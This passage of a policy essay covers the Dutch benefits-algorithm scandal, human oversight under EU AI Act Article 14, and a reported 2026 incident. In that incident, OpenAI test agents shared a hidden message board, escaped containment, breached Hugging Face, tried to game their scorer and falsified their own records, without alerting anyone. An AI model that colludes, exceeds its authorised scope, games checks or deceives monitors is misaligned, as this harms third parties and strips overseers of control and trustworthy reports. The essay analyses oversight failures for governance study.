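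About 5,500 of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected had been recognised as victims of the scandal by 2024. Since 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021, the model selected at most about 29 per cent of the victims. It may have affected others indirectly. In a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the finance ministry disclosed that the service had also given risk scores to teams investigating fraud, which it had denied to parliament four months earlier. The accounting firm PwC later found that sharing the scores with other agencies had not directly led to benefit cuts.

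The benefits service also compared 1,200 applications the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that officials had treated the first group more harshly. Two outside professors checked the study. Among childcare applicants, excluding those the researchers had picked because they were victims, 146 of 500 in the first group and 145 of 500 in the second were recognised victims.

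This suggests that how officials handled applications did more harm than how the model chose them. But the childcare comparison group consisted of people with large benefits, whom the service also considered high-risk, and the service had selected them using data prepared for the model. The study cannot show how any of these people would have fared if nobody had selected them.

### A pattern that nobody stopped

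Even if the model caused only part of the harm, its selections were discriminatory. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those it selected. Lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself for someone to be selected, but it raised their score. The regulator ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority in 2021. Removing the nationality indicator alone would not have solved the problem, because another indicator, how long ago a person had received a Dutch citizen number, was also linked to nationality.

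An official who reviews only the applications a model selects cannot see whether it selects one group disproportionately. Suppose four in ten of the applicants she reviews lack Dutch nationality, but only one in ten of all applicants do. Without the second figure, she cannot tell that the model is singling them out. Even if she handled every application fairly, this group would still be checked far more often than other applicants.

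The service's managers could have compared the two figures. They evaluated whether the software worked, how officials handled applications and how much money the model brought in, but the ministry admitted that the managers did not properly examine the results as a whole until late 2019. They removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

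Outsiders had asked about the use of nationality much earlier. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman, after hearing the service's explanation, said the rules were not designed to discriminate but could have that effect. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the privacy regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and it did not correct this statement until April 2019.

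The service stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

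### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* (amended text as of July 2026) lists what the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the Dutch reviewing officials had |
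|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Single applications, with no view of the overall results |
| Remain aware of automation bias | No score to trust too much |
| Interpret the output correctly | No output except the fact that the model had selected someone |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Power to approve an application, within very strict rules |
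| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | No such power, since managers decided whether to use the model |

Article 14 would have given these officials more information, but most of its requirements concern a person reviewing one result. Monitoring for anomalies could include checking whom a system selects overall, but only if an agency assigns someone that task and gives them the figures, which the article does not specifically require.

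A system must also stop "in a safe state". For benefits, this should mean that payments continue. If an agency froze every application that a faulty model had flagged, families would go without money while engineers looked for the fault.

The article explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the article makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of the bias. They find that responsibility is divided unevenly between these companies and the organisations that use the systems. A company can write a warning in the manual, but the agency using the system decides how many applications an official must clear in a day.

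The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or deportation.

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, and certain uses in policing, asylum, courts, schools and emergency services. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, so it would almost certainly have covered the Dutch model. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a targeting system or a nuclear warning model.

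None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Article 14* will apply to the uses in Annex III, which include benefits, from 2 December 2027, almost seven years after the Dutch government fell. It will apply to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. Amendments in 2026 delayed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

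Laws like Article 14 assume that a suitably equipped person can oversee an algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that this assumption is mostly wrong. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant.

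The policies require different kinds of human involvement. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition. The Dutch model would have complied with the first two rules, since an official made every decision.

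Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. He finds that the vast majority of research supports this, and that policymakers who require human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. People rely too much on algorithms' advice, as they did in the automation-bias experiments with aircraft and drones.

His second criticism is that if the reviewer cannot catch the errors, requiring human review makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and suppliers can then blame a junior official for a failure that began with their decision to use the system.

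The Dutch case supports the second criticism better than the first. The officials had no score to over-rely on, and they were applying rules that their superiors and the courts had approved. But their involvement made the model sound safer than it was. In its 2022 letter, the ministry still stressed that the model had made no automated decisions about benefits.

Green would let governments use algorithms but move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. The agency must also show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency must publish the justification,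 and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

Under this procedure, the Dutch service would have had to show that officials who saw neither scores nor reasons could catch the model's mistakes. It is hard to imagine what evidence the service could have offered. But a democratic body might have approved the model in 2013, when politicians were demanding action against fraud. The deputy ombudsman's questions that year did not stop the model. The model also kept learning, so approval would have had to expire or depend on regular checks of whom it selected.

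The AI Act goes part of the way towards Green's proposal. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights. They must also notify a regulator of the results. They do not need the public's approval, and they do not have to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

### What individual review can still do

Algorithms apply the same logic to everyone, and Green accepts that just decisions sometimes require a person to consider individual circumstances. No indicator in the model would have shown, for example, that a parent had missed a payment because she was in hospital, or that the benefits service had lost her documents.

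The Dutch records contain some evidence that reviewing decisions can correct mistakes. In the service's sample, 67 of the 600 childcare applicants whom the model had selected objected or asked for a new decision, and officials found in favour of 46 of them. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so the first decisions were probably not wrong this often overall. Still, a reviewer who hears from the applicant has information that the first official lacked. However, few people ask for a review. The nearly 93,000 applications the model selected led to only about 3,700 formal objections.

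Recent experiments give less support for human review without such information. In a study reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. Their task was close to what Article 14 expects of overseers, although the decisions were not real and the participants had little time to learn the system.

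Dutch civil servants did better in an earlier experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, published in 2023. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's, and showed no sign of following it more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal, then recent, had made the civil servants more careful. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

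A benefits agency therefore needs two kinds of oversight. Officials who can question applicants should decide individual cases, and someone else should regularly compare the people a model selects with all applicants. The person making that comparison also needs officials to review a random sample of applications, because the errors found among selected applications can't be used to estimate errors among the rest. The Dutch service did review some random applications, but it used them to train the model.

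### Language models in government offices

The Dutch privacy regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the scandal and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). The benefits service says it cannot check every application by hand, and in December 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefits.

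Governments have also begun to use frontier models for office work. A British government team built Consult, a tool that uses language models to sort the public's responses to proposed policies into themes. In May 2025 the government announced that Scottish officials had used it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and that its results were close to those of officials who sorted the responses themselves. Consult is part of a set of tools called Humphrey, which The Guardian reported was based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

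Officials running a consultation check the themes and correct the sorting of responses, and ministers answer for how they use the results. Britain's data protection regulator can investigate how the tool handles personal information, but no independent body has to approve such a tool before a department uses it. The EU's rules do not apply to the British government, and sorting consultation responses would probably not count as high-risk under them anyway.

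The stakes are much lower than in benefits decisions, because nobody loses money if the tool puts a comment under the wrong theme. But if it regularly missed an objection that mattered to a small group, an official who read only the themes would not notice, and the minister might never hear about the objection. Officials could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the original responses before they look at the tool's summary.

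## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

When a tool sorts consultation responses, an official can correct the results before a minister relies on them. AI agents act directly on other computers, so their mistakes may do harm before anyone reviews them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that they had done so.

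### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

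Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one found a way to leave messages for the others, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging ideas. Agents then reached the internet through flaws in OpenAI's internal software. They used leaked passwords and other flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, and copied some private data and code.

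OpenAI allowed an investigation by three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

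The researchers concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject codes obtained this way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how codes were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs on the first night and got full marks.

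OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues had 100 of the attackers' records classified. In about 60, the agents were mainly after the scorer, and in about 30 they were mainly after solutions or other agents' work, though the two motives were hard to separate. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

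The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, although a few refused. None alerted a person, and at most six considered it, one of which noted that it had no user to tell. OpenAI has since begun to reward models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which might have removed much of the motive for this attack.

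### What people knew and when

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face, as OpenAI set out in its full technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run; the staff on call advise that they need not stop it |
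| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
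| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and found that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the worst was long over. Many of the leading agents had stopped early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs. This was luck, since OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

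The advice of 27 June was the clearest failure of oversight. Staff had found the message board and could have stopped the run, but they treated it as a minor problem. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, although another team had seen one in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reaches a similar judgement.

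OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

The outside investigation covered much less than this timeline. OpenAI set the period investigated, agreed the seven questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers examined how the agents behaved in July, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or how managers responded. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

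Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records, many of them very long, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of what the agents did is well supported by messages and records they could check, but the percentages for motive are less certain.

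### Was it foreseeable?

This kind of attack was foreseeable. AI developers have known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to score well, which they call reward hacking. The ExploitGym paper had warned that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs might be impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed that training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and had increasingly tried to probe its surroundings.

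Nobody could have predicted that the attack would target Hugging Face, happen on 11 July or involve hundreds of agents. The agents' cooperation was especially hard to predict from tests of single agents. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result.

Cooperation matters so much because the first agent to escape can tell all the others how. If each of n agents has an independent chance p of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, which would look quite safe in a test of a single agent, the chance of at least one escape among 1,200 agents is about 70 per cent. Only one or two are likely to get out if the agents cannot communicate, but many more could if they share a message board.

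The agents recorded much of what they were doing, and why, in words that a security officer could have understood, but nobody was reading the records at the time. Future records may be less reliable, because the agents worked hard on ways to falsify their own records and successfully tested them on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same methods could deceive a person who relies on those records.

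### The case that security was the problem

Many security specialists would see familiar mistakes here. Separate agents shared a password, the monitoring did not cover the riskiest tests, and warnings did not reach the people who needed them. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) summarizes this view. The view is encouraging because companies already know how to isolate computers and respond to alerts.

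Weak security explains well why the attack succeeded and lasted so long, but less well why the agents attempted it. An ordinary program that cannot finish its task stops with an error message. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the model's adherence to its developers' intentions) as of security. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, so installing every available security update would not have contained them.

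Better security would still have made a great difference. OpenAI's customers get a version with more safeguards and clearer instructions. In preliminary experiments, these cut the rate at which a model broke into computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI can improve these protections now, but nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably respect its limits.

### Other incidents

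Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which dated back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. These breaches were easier to foresee than the attack on Hugging Face, because a model asked to attack computers is likely to attack the wrong ones if the test's boundaries are faulty.

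In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, two months after the company began tightening its security. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Agents can also exceed their limits when there is no mistake in the security settings. In May, one of OpenAI's agents needed a file that was missing from its training task. The agent had internet access, which OpenAI had given it, and looked for the file using a Hugging Face password that someone had accidentally made public. This happened in training, but an agent doing office work could easily come across a missing file and an exposed password. Owners can expect some agents to misuse such a password, but they can't predict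 which agents will do so or when.

### Who can stop what

The incidents led to new forms of oversight, most of which leave the decision to stop with the company that built the model.

| Measure | Who decides | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a severe alert | Staff on duty, under company rules | The activity that caused the alert |
| Training pause | The company | Further training and, in September, internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models |
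| Shelved release | The company | Use by customers, but not testing inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, which grants them access | Nothing directly, though they can raise the alarm |
| Safety case | The company, under its own guidelines | A training run without good evidence of safety |
| White House accord | A committee of each company's board | Practices that the committee tells managers to change |

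Under OpenAI's most useful new rule, staff on duty are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A similar rule might have helped Knight Capital in 2012, when its engineers tried to diagnose a trading fault while the system was still losing money.

The best default depends on whether it is worse to act on a false alarm or to ignore a real one. Acting on a false nuclear warning could start a war, but in an AI test, ignoring a real alarm is usually worse, because stopping by mistake wastes only time and money. A response within thirty minutes would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server across several of the company's systems. Stopping faster agents might require an automatic shutdown,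 which OpenAI says it is working towards.

#### Training pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some training in August and moved staff to safety work. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The research model had learned to cheat during this stage. But pausing training does not restrain models already in use, so after the September incident OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally.

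That second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with tighter containment, as it announced three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

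The pause was useful because it exposed weaknesses that a model might otherwise have exploited during training. But OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough.

#### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests. This refusal to deploy protects customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the agents that attacked it ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

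#### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. With this access, evaluators can examine unreleased models and internal records and speak with the staff who work with them, so they may find problems before an incident.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed several weaknesses they had found during an early trial of outside evaluation at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside evaluators would be a much stronger safeguard if they could recheck repairs and publish their findings without the company's approval.

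#### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of documented argument that Matlin wants before armed forces rely on language models. OpenAI calls such a safety case an "aspirational north star" because engineers understand AI models far less well than aircraft or nuclear reactors.

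A safety case for the July tests would have had to claim, with evidence, that agents could not reach the internet or each other. The team that saw a message board in May could have refuted this claim, but a reviewer who had not heard from that team might have accepted the rebuilt service as sufficient. Reviewers need to know about such problems to judge a safety case well, and OpenAI's guidelines sensibly include investigating earlier incidents.

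#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of independent board members reviews the results and makes managers fix any problems.

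The accord is a single page and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards, which the auditor will presumably have to check, by 31 January 2027.

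The independent committee is the most promising layer because it can overrule a manager who wants to keep to a schedule. But its members owe their duties to the company, which also chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors could also repeat the mistake of Knight Capital's compliance staff, who never looked for missing controls.

The government has stronger powers than the accord suggests. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify. Such investigations can expose a company that misled the public about safety, but they usually come after the harm.

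### The dispute over pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and global cooperation (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Global cooperation has barely begun, though the United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

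Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. OpenAI's pauses support his view, since the company did not wait for its competitors to stop.

Whether companies can be relied on to pause without coordination depends on how much business they would lose. Suppose a pause would spare each of two rival companies an average loss of 6 units from incidents. Each would lose 8 units of business by pausing alone, but only 2 if both paused. Neither would pause alone, though both would gain by pausing together. If pausing alone cost only 4 units, Zuckerberg would be right that no coordination was needed. The pauses so far have been short, and a six-month pause would probably cost much more.

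The company's calculation also leaves out harm to others. If incidents would cause outsiders such as Hugging Face another 5 units of loss, the pause prevents a total loss of 11, but a company that bears only its own share will still not pause. Making it pay for their losses would change its decision even without an agreement between rivals. A federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws could do this. It is due to report around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

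Trump opposes a slowdown. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His vice-president has defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). One argument for this position is that leading companies might use safety concerns to obtain regulations that keep out competitors, as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned. This concern is reasonable for any agreement that lets the leading companies decide how fast everyone may go, but it is a weaker objection to embedded evaluators or liability for damage, which need not stop a newcomer from catching up.

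Critics of the voluntary approach object that it leaves the decision with the companies under oversight. OpenAI's conduct is good evidence for this objection, because the company let the June run continue, set the period that outside investigators could examine and decided when to resume training. It also published a detailed account of its failures, but a company with more to hide could have refused to do so. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, so at least one company that signed the accord had asked for more than the accord requires.

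An outside regulator would probably not have stopped the attack once it began, because it could not have learned of the attack and acted within 13 hours. A regulator could have done more on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its internal services. With the power to delay the restart, it could have insisted on seeing every earlier report of agents communicating, including the one from May.
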